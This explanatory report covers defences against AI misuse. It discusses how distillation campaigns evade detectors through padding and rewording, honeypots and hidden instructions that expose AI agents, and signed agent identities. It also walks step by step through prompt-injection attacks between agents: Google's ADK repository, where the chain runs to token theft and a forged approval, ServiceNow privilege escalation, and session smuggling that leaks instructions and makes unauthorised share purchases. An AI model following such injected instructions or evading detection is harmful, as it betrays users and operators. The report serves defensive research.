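The most robust detector summarises each account's messages as a list of numbers describing how their topics differ from those of recent ordinary traffic. It then compares the lists by cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of each account's difference but not its size. The detector looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same direction, and raises an alarm if the group is more unusual than nearly all the groups it found in past weeks. An attacker who mixes harmless questions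 into an account might shrink its difference from (8, 6) to (4, 3) without changing the direction. This padding worked against an earlier version of the detector, which gave more weight to accounts with larger differences.

After fixing the design, Khilar tested both versions on 17 later weeks of traffic. The table shows how often they raised an alarm.

| Group of accounts | Earlier version | Direction only |
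|---|---|---|
| Attackers sending maths questions from a dataset | 86% | 100% |
| The same, with half the messages harmless | 0% | 57% |
| Attackers sending a selection of real users' questions | 0% | 4% |
| Honest test of the model from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |
| No added group (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Detectors that judged each account separately had caught almost none of the attacks in earlier tests on the same kind of traffic.

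The attackers made up 14–50% of the accounts in these experiments, far more than on a large commercial service. When attackers made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably without too many false alarms. An attacker could also start slowly, so that the detector learned to treat the campaign as normal traffic. This cut the better detector's catch rate on the undisguised campaign from 98% to 32%.

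### Rewording every message

A bot can use a language model to reword its template for each message. The invented request for a product description might become "I need about fifty simple words on a chair for our website", which shares almost no text with the pattern LPDetective would have extracted. Luo and colleagues describe their method as resistant to disguised templates, but they report no test with reworded messages.

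Khilar tested rewording by having a small language model rewrite maths problems in the style of real users. A classifier could distinguish the rewrites from real messages with an AUC of 0.97–0.98, and only 7.9% passed as user-written. But when the attacking accounts sent a selection that matched real maths questions as closely as possible, every detector missed them.

Disguising the questions made the answers less useful to the attacker for training a model. Khilar trained a very small model on the answers each campaign would have collected and tested it on school maths problems. The model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points with 3,000 undisguised questions but by only 4.4 points with 3,000 disguised ones, partly because the disguised selection was equivalent to only 151 different rewrites. A stronger model could probably write a larger supply of convincing questions. The disadvantage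 disappeared when the model being trained already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format.

Some attackers can use real people's questions instead of inventing their own. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through the 5,380 accounts in the table. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day. If such traffic is statistically the same as ordinary traffic, no detector that reads only the messages can distinguish the two.

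### Honest customers who use templates

Businesses also send prompts built from templates. A travel agency may request the same kind of description for 500 hotels, and a software company may test a model with thousands of standard questions. In Khilar's experiment, the better detector flagged an honest test from ten accounts every week.

A simple argument shows why a better detector might not help. Suppose an honest group whose messages are statistically identical to an attacker's appears in a share *h* of weeks. If the detector flags the attacker with probability *P*, it must also flag the honest group with probability *P*. This alone causes false alarms in a share *hP* of all weeks. An operator who accepts false alarms in at most a share *f* of weeks therefore needs

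*P* ≤ *f*/*h*.

If the honest group appears in 10% of weeks and the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of them all, the detector can catch the attacker at most 10% of the time.

The operator can avoid this limit by using information from outside the messages. Khilar's software found 96–100% of the attacking accounts when it started with 30% of them already identified, as an operator might be able to do from payment records. The test favored the software, because it was given the number of accounts to look for and Khilar chose the thresholds using the test data.

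Khilar also simulated slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at random times to see whether its work moved to other accounts. The test detected this in every run with an attacker who reassigned the work, but it also flagged honest teams with a backup system 82–98% of the time. If the operator asks, a business that sends templates can explain what it is doing, and the operator can then move it to an account meant for automated use.

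## Honeypots and hidden questions that reveal an AI visitor

An operator can actively test a single visitor by displaying something that a person would ignore but a language model would act on, such as a hidden instruction or a fake password, and watching what the visitor does next. Searching the logs for repeated prompts and linked accounts works only after a program has sent enough messages to form a pattern.

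Most of the evidence on such tests comes from decoy servers, questionnaires and sign-up forms. Very little comes from chat windows, where most visitors are customers and some may send an AI assistant to chat for them.

### Palisade's decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy system that looks valuable or poorly protected but has no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it is suspicious. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one built at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, to find out whether language models were attacking servers.

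The researchers started with Cowrie, free software that imitates a server where administrators log in remotely and type commands. They made it look vulnerable, ran it on ten internet addresses in various countries, and used domain names that sounded sensitive, such as one suggesting a government defence project. They planted instructions in the welcome message, in the output of common commands and in some files. One instruction was to enter a made-up command containing the name of the first US president.

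An ordinary attacking program follows a script and can't answer such a question. A person can, but needs time to read and type, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. In their own trials, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Most of the ordinary programs that attacked the honeypot were just as fast, so speed alone doesn't reveal a language model. The method depends on combining the two tests, with these assumptions about each kind of visitor:

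| Visitor | Follows the planted instruction | Replies within 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | No | Usually |
| Person | Rarely | No |
| Agent running on a language model | Often | Usually |

Palisade counts a visitor that follows the instruction as a potential AI agent, and as a confirmed agent if it also replies fast enough. One visitor followed the instruction with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, although it would not reveal its original instructions. Another also complied but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought it was probably a person.

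Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, give the latest count from Palisade Research's honeypot project. By early 2026, it had recorded over 21 million connection attempts, 14 potential AI agents and three confirmed ones. In February 2025, the project's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 10.8 million attempts, eight potential agents and one confirmed agent.

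The planted instruction produced few false alarms. Even if all 14 potential agents were people or ordinary programs, the rate would be one false alarm per 1.5 million attempts. But nearly all the traffic came from scripts that can't read, which are much less likely to trigger false alarms than people who read every line.

The number of agents the honeypot missed is unknown, because an agent that ignores the instruction looks like any other program. If only one agent in ten complied, the 14 detections would imply about 140 agents, still fewer than one attempt in 100,000. But there may be fewer attackers than detections. A Palisade Research dashboard from December 2025 traces the 14 detections to seven addresses. Two of those addresses are almost identical and account for six of the detections.

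The number of attempts is also a poor measure of how common AI attackers are. A single address made more than 156,000 of them, and a capable agent might avoid servers that look cheap. The count is now most of a year old.

The 1.7-second limit can reject real agents. In a later experiment, reported in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), an attacking agent running on a small local model averaged about ten seconds per request. Palisade would have classed it as a potential agent at most, and might have taken it for a person.

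To reveal a language model, a planted instruction also has to require understanding. *Prompt Injection Experiment* describes a web page with instructions for visiting agents to fetch an address and fill in a second piece of information. Of 48 outside requests, 11 included the code from the planted address, but none of those supplied the information. The visitors included GPTBot and Baiduspider, which openly collect web pages for OpenAI and the Chinese search company Baidu. Software that fetches every address it finds could produce the same result, so a fetched address is weak evidence that a language model read the instruction. A correct answer to Palisade's question about the president is much stronger evidence.

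### Trap questions in sign-up forms

Some online communities use similar instructions to keep bots out. In September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published an email describing a survey of Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The sender, agentatwork, claims to be an autonomous AI agent. When a reader suspected that a person was behind it, Schneier replied that this was possible and that the emails he had published "read like AI speak". The findings don't depend on who did the survey, because the forms are public and the sender released the tool that collected them.

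The survey contacted 497 forums, of which 477 responded and 257 required new members to answer an application question. Eight of the 257 forms, or 3.1%, contained an instruction meant for a machine. The largest forum, lemmy.ml, tells bots to ignore the rest of the form and answer a simple sum. Forums with such an instruction had about 13% of the network's 530,509 users, mainly because of lemmy.ml's size.

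One application form contains a hidden instruction, written in 59 special characters that take up no space on the screen. Software can decode them into a request to list "safety" as an interest. An applicant who lists it for no apparent reason has probably used a language model.

A simple program could check the answers on only three of the eight forms. A moderator would have to read the answers on the others. The email doesn't report how many bots the questions caught or how many people they wrongly excluded, and its sender did not apply to any of the forums. The sender expects the trick to work only on naive models.

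A trap question can't show that no person was involved. Someone who wants to join but speaks little English might paste the form into a chatbot, ask for help and copy its answer back.

### Which decoys AI attackers choose

A decoy can also attract a visitor without giving any instruction. Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3 tested this with a questionnaire. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the company's white paper, reports results for 21 models from ten providers. Each model saw 174 made-up extracts from computer systems, such as file listings and web server logs, and marked the lines it would attack and those that looked like traps.

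The human comparison comes from *Honeyquest* (2024), which introduced the questionnaire. Its 47 participants were 35 professionals and 12 hacking competition players.

| Type of decoy | Models that took the bait | People who took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| In file listings | 82% | 42% |
| In web server settings | 87% | 54% |
| In a website's responses | 84% | 36% |
| In requests to a website | 70% | 30% |
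| Overall | 78.5% | 37% |

Conspicuous decoy passwords and keys worked best, attracting the models 83–100% of the time and people 46–66%. The models also identified 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for people. Decoys had reduced people's chance of finding a real weakness by about 22%, but they didn't distract the models in this way, presumably because the models could mark both the decoy and the weakness.

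The white paper claims that models often took the bait even when they suspected a trap. When a model identified a trap in its written reasoning, it still marked it for attack 73% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and took 73% of the bait, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% and took 68%. Similarly, *BrowseSafe++* found that models often follow prompt injections they can recognise.

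But one of the white paper's examples doesn't fit the claim well. The model Kimi K2.5 correctly flagged two lines as decoys, then chose to attack a different line that was also a trap. If the 73% includes cases like this, it overstates how often models knowingly attacked traps.

The comparison with people has problems too. A model that marked more lines of every kind would fall for more decoys and also find more real weaknesses. The white paper doesn't report how often the models marked harmless lines, which would show whether decoys attracted them more than other lines did. Marking a suspected trap in a questionnaire also has no consequences for a model.

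hrbrmstr (2026) points out in an independent commentary, *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, that each model answered a fixed prompt once, without tools or memory. hrbrmstr also describes a conflicting result from the security company Tracebit, which found that telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. Horizon3 has a commercial interest in the subject, since the page that offers *Hacking the Hackers* also promotes NodeZero, its product for testing a company's defences.

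### Agents with a task to finish

Agents that can act behave differently from models filling in a questionnaire. Ghifiardi asked an agent to export records from a test server that leaked a real key, which worked like a password. The server also had decoys, including a backup file with a fake key. In two sessions with decoys, the agent found the real key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. It had no reason to keep looking once it had a key that worked, whereas Horizon3's models had to consider every line they were shown.

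Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one, putting the decoy where the agent had to look. An agent running on a smaller model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions, and the server cut it off each time. In another 20 sessions, Ghifiardi closed the leak instead, and no agent exported any records. The decoy prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did, but it identified the attacker.

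These were small models attacking a single artificial system. A better-informed attacker may also avoid honeypots. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, found that agents identified 97% of honeypots when their instructions explained the usual signs, compared with 19% otherwise.

Researchers have also designed decoys around weaknesses specific to language models. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky use the models' biases, limited memory and way of dividing text into tokens to mislead agents or trap them in loops. An ordinary customer in a chat window would have no reason to encounter such a trap, but a customer's own AI assistant could get caught in one.

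### What carries over to a chat window

The closest published test to a chat with an AI visitor comes from Thinkst, a company that sells decoys. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a web service that pretends to run on a language model, offers to help a visiting agent and asks it questions. If the agent plays along, the service raises an alarm. In Thinkst's internal tests, agents running on a range of models played along every time, but the company doesn't give the number of trials. When the service asked one agent for its real security key, the agent supplied a made-up one, which was useless for tracing it but still helped expose it. As with Palisade's servers, honest customers had no reason to use the service.

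Bait inside real chatbot conversations has so far been meant to expose malicious intent rather than to identify AI visitors. During a multi-turn attack, *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) uses a second model to write replies that look attractive to an attacker but contain nothing usable. A person who pursues the bait would raise the same alarm as a program. There appears to be no published test of how well hidden questions separate AI visitors from people on a working customer-service chatbot.

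Decoys with no legitimate use should carry over best. An operator could put a random code in the system prompt and search the chats for it. Anyone who types the code has almost certainly seen the prompt. A shop could also create order numbers that belong to no customer. With 100 decoys among ten million possible numbers, a random guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting one. An honest customer who mistypes a number will almost never hit a decoy, but a program that tries 100,000 numbers will hit one on average. Both kinds of decoy work whether the visitor is a person or a program.

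Hidden instructions transfer less well to chatbots. The chatbot's reply could include text that a browser doesn't display, such as a request to use a certain word in the next message. An agent that reads the page's underlying text might comply, but one that works from screenshots wouldn't see the request. A model trained to resist prompt injection should ignore the request, so the test will miss more agents as their defences improve.

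The instruction is also a prompt injection against the visitor, which may be a customer's assistant. The shop should therefore never use it to request private data or change what the assistant does for its user. Even a harmless request could make a well-protected assistant treat the shop as hostile and abandon a purchase.

Response times are harder to interpret in a chat. A customer may write the next question while the chatbot is still answering, or paste in a message prepared earlier. A bot's author can also add delays, which would greatly slow a scan of millions of servers but barely affect one conversation about a refund.

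The biggest difference is who the visitors are. Suppose that 10,000 conversations include 300 with customers' assistants and ten with attacking programs, and that a hidden question catches 80% of both. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,690 people, perhaps because they pasted the chat into a translation tool. Of the roughly 258 visitors flagged, 96% would be language models but only eight, or 3%, would be attackers, so a flag would be nearly useless as a reason to block someone.

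### Customers' assistants and screen readers

In one run of Ghifiardi's experiments, a harmless agent had the correct key in its instructions but lost access because it instead used a fake one it came across, which had been planted as bait. In another run, a legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. The usual argument for honeypots assumes that honest users stick to what they were given, but an AI assistant may not. Ghifiardi therefore recommends a temporary response, such as the 15-minute block used in the experiments.

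An operator has good reasons to serve such assistants. A customer may ask one to change a hotel booking, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to handle insurance claims and personal finances. An operator whose chatbot turns away every program would lose these customers.

Hidden text can also mislead people who use screen readers, which read pages aloud, usually for people who are blind or have poor sight. Some methods of hiding text only change how the page looks, so a screen reader may still read the text out. A listener can ignore an instruction addressed to bots. But if the hidden text tells applicants to list an interest, it sounds like a genuine requirement, and a person who follows it would fail the test.

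None of the studies above measured this problem. Before using hidden text, an operator should test the page with several screen readers, and never reject someone solely for following the hidden instruction. A visible trap question addressed to bots is fairer, but easier for an attacker to notice.

### What a signed identity proves

An honest assistant could identify itself without being tested, but at present it has little reason to. In another email that Schneier published from a self-described AI agent, the agent complains that websites refuse bots whether or not they identify themselves. A plain-text declaration wouldn't help the operator much anyway, because any program can claim to be a well-known company's assistant.

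A digital signature makes the claim checkable. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, for example, lets the company that runs an agent sign the agent's requests to websites. In general, such a system works as follows:

1. The company creates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to calculate a signature from the details of a request.
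3. The website uses the public key to check that the signature matches the request.

Unlike the message authentication codes described for chat histories, a signature lets the website check a request without being able to forge one.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the company's private key signed the request and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. As Mittelsteadt and colleagues note, Web Bot Auth identifies the organisation behind an agent but doesn't distinguish one of its agents from another. The operator can still set limits for each company, recognise impostors and report abuse to someone who can investigate.

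As with signed chat messages, the signature contains no information about intent. If someone had used a reputable company's assistant to ask Meta for control of a stranger's Instagram account, the assistant could have sent a correctly signed request. An attacker can also hijack an honest agent through prompt injection, and the agent's signatures will still be valid.

More detailed proposals would add an identifier for each agent, the person or company that authorised it, and a list of permitted actions. A registry would track valid identifiers and cancel compromised ones. Mittelsteadt and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary hospital's agent that submits claims to an insurer. After an attacker hijacks it, the agent starts requesting a patient's old insurance records. Its identity is still genuine, but the request exceeds its declared permissions, so the insurer can detect and block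 the request, then use the agent's identity to contact the hospital.

Several groups are developing such systems, and many of their formats are incompatible. *Agents of Chaos* notes that NIST, the US standards agency, made agent identity a priority of an initiative it announced in February 2026. Detailed identities could expose customers' personal data or a company's business relationships, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect privacy law to limit what websites can collect and keep.

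Attackers who run their own models will usually have no recognised identity, but a missing signature is only useful evidence if most honest agents have one. Suppose that a share *s* of harmless agents sign their requests and that attacking agents never do. If an operator already knows that a visitor is a program, a missing signature multiplies the odds of an attack by

1 / (1 − *s*).

A missing signature raises the odds that an agent is malicious by a factor of only 1.25 if 20% of harmless agents sign, but by a factor of 20 if 95% do. This evidence is weaker when attackers steal keys or misuse signed assistants.

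An unsigned visitor to a chatbot could be a customer, a customer's assistant or an attacker, because people don't sign their messages and an agent that works through an ordinary browser session may look exactly like a person. The operator can encourage honest agents to identify themselves by offering signed ones a faster route for routine tasks such as tracking a parcel. Before changing an account or paying a refund, though, the operator should require the same proof of the customer's permission whether or not the request is signed.

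## Google's ADK repository, where one bot could set off another

Two programs that answer messages automatically can keep triggering each other's replies without any attacker. Suppose two colleagues on holiday have each set their email to answer every message with an out-of-office notice. Once one colleague's notice reaches the other, the programs will keep exchanging notices until a mailbox fills up or someone intervenes.

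In 2026 a security researcher showed that this kind of triggering could be dangerous. In a code repository run by Google, an outsider could get a public bot to start a second, more powerful one. Email developers had dealt with the harmless version of this problem decades earlier, and some of their remedies would have stopped the attack too.

### Mail loops and the old remedies

*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), published as RFC 3834, is the internet standard on automatic email replies. Besides simple loops, it covers a fault that programmers call "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one message causes several others and each of those does the same. For example, if three automatic repliers were on one mailing list, each notice would draw replies from the other two, so the number of notices would double each round and pass a million in the twentieth.

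Moore's main remedy is for programs to label their automatic messages with a field called Auto-Submitted. Its value is "auto-replied" for automatic replies and "auto-generated" for messages sent on a schedule. A program that receives either kind should not answer. If Anna writes to Ben while both are away, Ben's program sends her one labelled notice, and Anna's program ignores it.

Under the standard, an out-of-office program should also not send the same notice to the same person more than once in several days, with seven days as the default. This limit works even if the other program leaves out the label, because each program stops after one notice. A program can also leave its return address empty, so replies have nowhere to go, and ignore mail from addresses that mail software commonly uses. Chat services such as Discord label bot accounts for a similar reason, and developers often have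 their bots ignore other bots.

Two more of Moore's rules concern abuse. An automatic reply should not repeat much of the original message, because someone could use it to pass on spam under another sender's name. And a service that acts on emailed requests should not do anything with side effects, such as adding someone to a mailing list, without reasonable assurance that the person affected authorised it. Moore warned that these measures limit the damage but can't prevent every attack, since email addresses are easy to forge.

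### Loops between language models

Software can easily detect repeated out-of-office notices because they are identical, but language models can word every reply differently. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers tried four times to get agents on Discord into a loop. One conversation between two agents lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is less than 7,000 tokens a day, too little to set off most spending alarms. A limit on consecutive replies between two bots would have ended the conversation within minutes. The person who started it did not own either agent, so an attacker could waste an owner's money in the same way.

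Labels can also confuse an agent. When the researchers had one agent contact another named Flux, Flux saw its own earlier messages tagged with its user ID and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself.

An agent can also loop without a partner. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for endless loops in agents' code. The scanner reported 74 potential loops in 6,549 projects. In one confirmed case, a program kept asking a model for a plan until it could read the answer, with no limit on the number of attempts. A cap on attempts, tokens or time would stop such a loop, but it doesn't protect against harm that takes only a single message, as in Google's repository.

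### Two kinds of bot in one repository

The Agent Development Kit (ADK) is Google's toolkit for building agents. Its Python code is in a public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and work on it together. Anyone can report a problem there (an "issue") or propose a change to the code (a "pull request"). A maintainer decides whether to merge the change into the project.

In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) of the security company Pillar Security found two groups of agents in the repository. Agents in the first group started automatically when someone opened an issue or pull request. One of them, the triage bot, sorted pull requests and had only three tools, which let it read, label and comment on them.

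The second group was for maintainers. If a comment began with a certain command, a program called a dispatcher started one of these agents and gave it the rest of the comment as a prompt. The agent could then review code or change issues and pull requests. Before starting it, the dispatcher checked the commenter's relationship to the repository. According to DevVaibhav07 (2026), a GitHub user, the commenter had to be an owner, a member or a collaborator. DevVaibhav07 suggested adding the same check to three of the public workflows (series of steps that GitHub runs automatically), which any GitHub user could start until then.

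The check failed because the triage bot used an ordinary user account, adk-bot, which had a collaborator's rights. Google's developers had given the bot a long-lived access token for that account. GitHub normally gives each workflow a temporary token, and to prevent loops, comments posted with a temporary token don't start other workflows. But GitHub treated adk-bot's comments as a person's, so they could start workflows, and the dispatcher treated them as a trusted person's.

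### The chain from a pull request to a merge

The attack that Lisichkin worked out has eight steps:

1. An outsider opens a pull request. Its description includes instructions that look like part of the project's normal procedure.
2. The triage bot starts automatically and reads the description.
3. The bot follows the instructions and posts a comment that begins with the second agent's command.
4. The dispatcher finds that the comment's author, adk-bot, is a collaborator, and accepts the command.
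5. The second agent starts, with the rest of the comment as its prompt.
6. The agent runs commands that give the attacker its temporary token, which can change issues and pull requests.
7. The attacker uses the token on another pull request, which contains malicious code. A trusted person now appears to have asked for a review, and the review bot appears to have approved the code.
8. A maintainer believes this record and merges the malicious code.

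Step 7 resembles the forged chat histories described earlier, except that the attacker wants to deceive a person. The token let its holder edit other people's comments, so the false request would have appeared under the name of someone the maintainer knew.

### What the researchers demonstrated

Only the beginning of this chain took place in Google's repository, where another researcher had got the triage bot to post a harmless marker. Lisichkin tested the rest in a replica, using his own accounts. The bot ignored his first instructions because its system prompt required it to follow the project's contributor guidelines, so he rewrote the instructions to look like a step in those guidelines. The bot then posted the comment, and the second agent started and listed its tools.

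A missing setting also allowed the second agent to run any command on the machine it ran on, which made the token easy to extract. Lisichkin staged the false approval in the replica as well. He had some evidence that it would work on the real site, because Google's review bot had approved changes in an earlier pull request there. Nobody merged malicious code into Google's project during the demonstration.

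Google accepted the report on 3 June 2026, a day after receiving it. It later hardened the repository and credited Lisichkin, but paid no reward. The panel declined to pay one because a maintainer still had to merge the change, and Google doesn't pay for attacks on its code that depend on deceiving someone. A maintainer who read the code carefully could have stopped the attack, but one who relied on the discussion and the bot's approval might not have, since the attack would have falsified both.

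On 5 June, Lisichkin reported a more serious attack path through newly added agents. It could have let anyone who opened an issue run commands and steal adk-bot's long-lived token and a Google Cloud key. Google fixed this too, and said the impact was reduced by an internal review that takes place before code reaches its own codebase.

Some accounts of the case overstate what happened. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, classes the case as an incident. Its AI-generated explanation counts the demonstrated attack paths as harm that has already occurred, but a demonstration in a replica fits the description of a hazard better.

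### Whether it was the first case

Lisichkin's article calls this the first practical, real-world case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. Baba Aissa (2026) repeated the claim in *Google touché par une première*, on the French news site Numerama. But Lisichkin's poster for the DEF CON 34 conference, *I'll just call you*, calls it only "one of the first documented" paths of this kind to compromising software that others depend on.

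At least two similar attacks became public in 2025. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested the agents in ServiceNow, software that companies use to handle support requests, or tickets. He created a user who could write tickets but not read other people's, and put instructions in one of that user's tickets. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent brought in a second one that could read and change records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, which the user could read. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user an administrator's rights.

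ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Default settings let the agents find each other, and they had the administrator's rights because the administrator had started the task. ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. In The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), Costello called the discovery alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI".

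*When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) reported the other attack, agent session smuggling, in November 2025. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a financial assistant that asked a malicious research assistant for market news. The research assistant sent extra requests before it delivered the news. In one test, these requests led the financial assistant to disclose its instructions and the user's earlier conversation. In another, they led it to buy ten shares without the user's consent. An ordinary user would have seen only the news summary. Unit 42 had not observed anyone using the technique in a real attack.

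Others had described related weaknesses. *One Agent to Rule Them All* concerns the "cards" that agents use to describe themselves to one another. Text from a card can become part of another agent's instructions. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) credit Lee and Tiwari with showing in 2024 that malicious prompts can copy themselves from agent to agent.

Pillar's claim therefore holds only in a narrow sense. Lisichkin found his flaw in a repository that Google was using, while Costello had set up the ServiceNow agents himself and Unit 42 had built both of its assistants. But Costello ran his whole attack on ServiceNow's product, which was in commercial use, while Lisichkin ran most of his in a replica. None of these reports describes an attack on a real victim.

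### Recording what caused each action

The dispatcher checked who had posted the comment, but detecting the attack also required checking what had led adk-bot to post it. An operator can record this in a cause log, which lists, for each action, the account that took it, the event that triggered it, and any text the agent read beforehand.

The log can then calculate how far to trust each action. Let *t*(*e*) be the trust that an operator places in the author of event *e*, with 0 for an outsider and 1 for a collaborator. The trust in the event itself is the lowest value anywhere in its chain of causes:

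*T*(*e*) = min(*t*(*e*), *T*(*c*₁), *T*(*c*₂), …),

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the events that triggered *e* and the texts that the agent read. An event with no earlier causes has *T*(*e*) = *t*(*e*).

The outsider's pull request has a trust of 0. The account adk-bot has a trust of 1, but its comment gets the lower of the two values, which is 0. The second agent requires 1, so the dispatcher should refuse to start it. When a maintainer types the same command after reading the pull request, the comment starts a new chain with a trust of 1, because a person decided to write it.

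The second agent reads outsiders' code, which may contain hidden instructions even if a real maintainer asked for the review. The formula therefore assigns a trust of 0 to everything the agent does after reading the code. The agent could still post its opinion, but it would need a person's confirmation for anything more powerful. An operator could reduce these requests for confirmation by counting only triggers, not the texts the agent reads, but the log would then miss an injection in the code under review.

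The software that runs the agent has to write the log, because if the model wrote its own entries, an attacker could tell it to name a maintainer as the cause. The log also doesn't cover other organisations' agents, which limits its use when agents interact on a public network.

The same log can stop loops. Each automatic reply gets a count one higher than that of the message that caused it, and a person's message resets the count to zero. With a limit of five, the nine-day conversation on Discord would have ended after five replies.

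### Labels, alerts and commands

Author labels should show separately what an account may do and who is using it. The label "collaborator" was correct for adk-bot but did not show that a program wrote its comments. GitHub's label for bots would not have helped, because adk-bot was an ordinary user account. The operator therefore has to keep a list of the accounts its programs use. It also helps to distinguish, as Moore's standard does, programs that run on a schedule from those that respond to someone, because an outsider can more easily choose when a responding program acts and what it reads.

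Once the log and labels are in place, an operator can set an alert for any privileged action that an outsider's message helped trigger. This should never happen in a well-designed repository, so even one case is worth investigating, as with Instagram reset links sent to unfamiliar addresses. If a repository deliberately lets outsiders start a privileged task, the operator would have to list that task as an exception.

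The most thorough remedy is to stop treating one agent's free text as a command for another. *Loop Engineering* (2026) recommends that agents coordinate through stored records instead of conversation. An agent hands over a task by changing its recorded status. An approval is a receipt that has a limited scope and works only once, and a review applies to one version of the code. In Google's repository, the triage bot could have chosen from a fixed list of labels, and maintainers could have started reviews with a button. The dispatcher would then have had no reason to search comments for commands.

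An attacker might still get the bot to choose the wrong label, so a label must not start a privileged agent either. Pillar Security's *Agent Session Smuggling and A2A Identity Impersonation* recommends authenticating every handover between agents and tying the agent's identity to the action it requests.

The table applies these methods to the eight steps.

| Step | What the operator could see | Response |
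|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsider opens a pull request | An outsider wrote the text | None, because this is normal |
| 2. Triage bot reads it | A program has read an outsider's text | Give the bot's next actions a trust of 0 |
| 3. Bot posts the comment | A program's comment begins with a command | Block the comment |
| 4. Dispatcher checks the author | The collaborator is a program | Refuse the command |
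| 5. Second agent starts | An outsider's message is among the triggers | Stop the agent and alert the maintainers |
| 6. Agent runs commands | The commands are not on the agent's list of tools | Block them and cancel the token |
| 7. Token changes another pull request | The job began with a different pull request, and it edits a person's comment | Reverse the changes and alert the maintainers |
| 8. Maintainer is about to merge | No person has approved this version of the code | Refuse the merge |

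Any one of the responses at steps 3 to 5 would have been enough. The later responses matter if the attacker finds another way to start the second agent. For step 8, the stolen token must not give access to the software that stores approvals, or the attacker could forge the approval too.

Two other proposals would have worked less well in Google's repository. AppOmni suggests comparing an agent's original task with the tools it uses. This would probably have exposed the ServiceNow attack, because an agent categorising a ticket doesn't need to copy it into another. But Google's triage bot used only its comment tool, as it did every day. Unit 42 recommends ending a conversation when another agent's requests drift from the user's original request. A share purchase has little to do with a request for news, but Lisichkin's instructions succeeded because they looked like part of the triage.

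DevVaibhav07's suggestion would have broken the chain at step 2 by preventing outsiders' pull requests from starting the triage bot. It would also have made the bot much less useful, since maintainers most need help with outsiders' pull requests. The proposed change for issues did not change scheduled runs, so an agent could still have read an outsider's text later.

Unit 42 also recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive actions through a channel that the model can't influence, such as a phone notification. This would have stopped the share purchase even if the malicious requests had been about shares from the start. The evidence was in the financial assistant's log, which had four extra entries between the request for news and the answer, including the purchase.

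### Measured defences between agents

Paul and Nandy tested four defences on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. One agent, the orchestrator, divided the work among the others. The researchers ran 50 versions of each of 14 attacks on three models. They counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role. They reported the result for the most vulnerable model.

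The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The columns show how the attack entered the system, except the last, which covers attempts to spread an attack by manipulating the orchestrator.

| Defence | User's message | Tool output | Another agent's message | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
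| Filter at every agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitor for unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The monitor comes closest to detecting when one bot triggers another. It uses a map of which agents normally message which others, and flags unexpected recipients, unusual volumes and steps in the wrong order. It cut successful attacks on the orchestrator by 84%. A similar map of Google's repository would have shown no link from the triage bot to the second agent, so the comment at step 3 would have stood out whatever its wording.

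Signing reduced attacks through other agents' messages by 91% because, as Paul and Nandy explain, injected instructions can't forge a valid signature. But a hijacked agent's signatures are still valid, and adk-bot did post the comment, so a signature alone would have reinforced the dispatcher's mistake. The record of origin would have been more useful because it lists everyone who contributed to a message and could have led back to the outsider.

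The filter had no effect on messages between agents. It looks for instructions in text that should contain only data, and agents often have good reason to send each other instructions.

The filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless inputs. If errors are independent and occur at that rate per message, a task with 15 messages between agents, as in the researchers' example, has about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. The filter should therefore trigger a second check rather than stop the task. Paul and Nandy give no false positive rate for the monitor, so its precision on a real system is unknown.

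The researchers report that 4.2% of attacks still succeeded with all four defences in place, although the figures in the last row average 3.2% when weighted the same way as the original rate. The models dated from 2024, and the researchers refined the attacks to get past the system prompts, not the new defences. They expect an adaptive attacker to do better.

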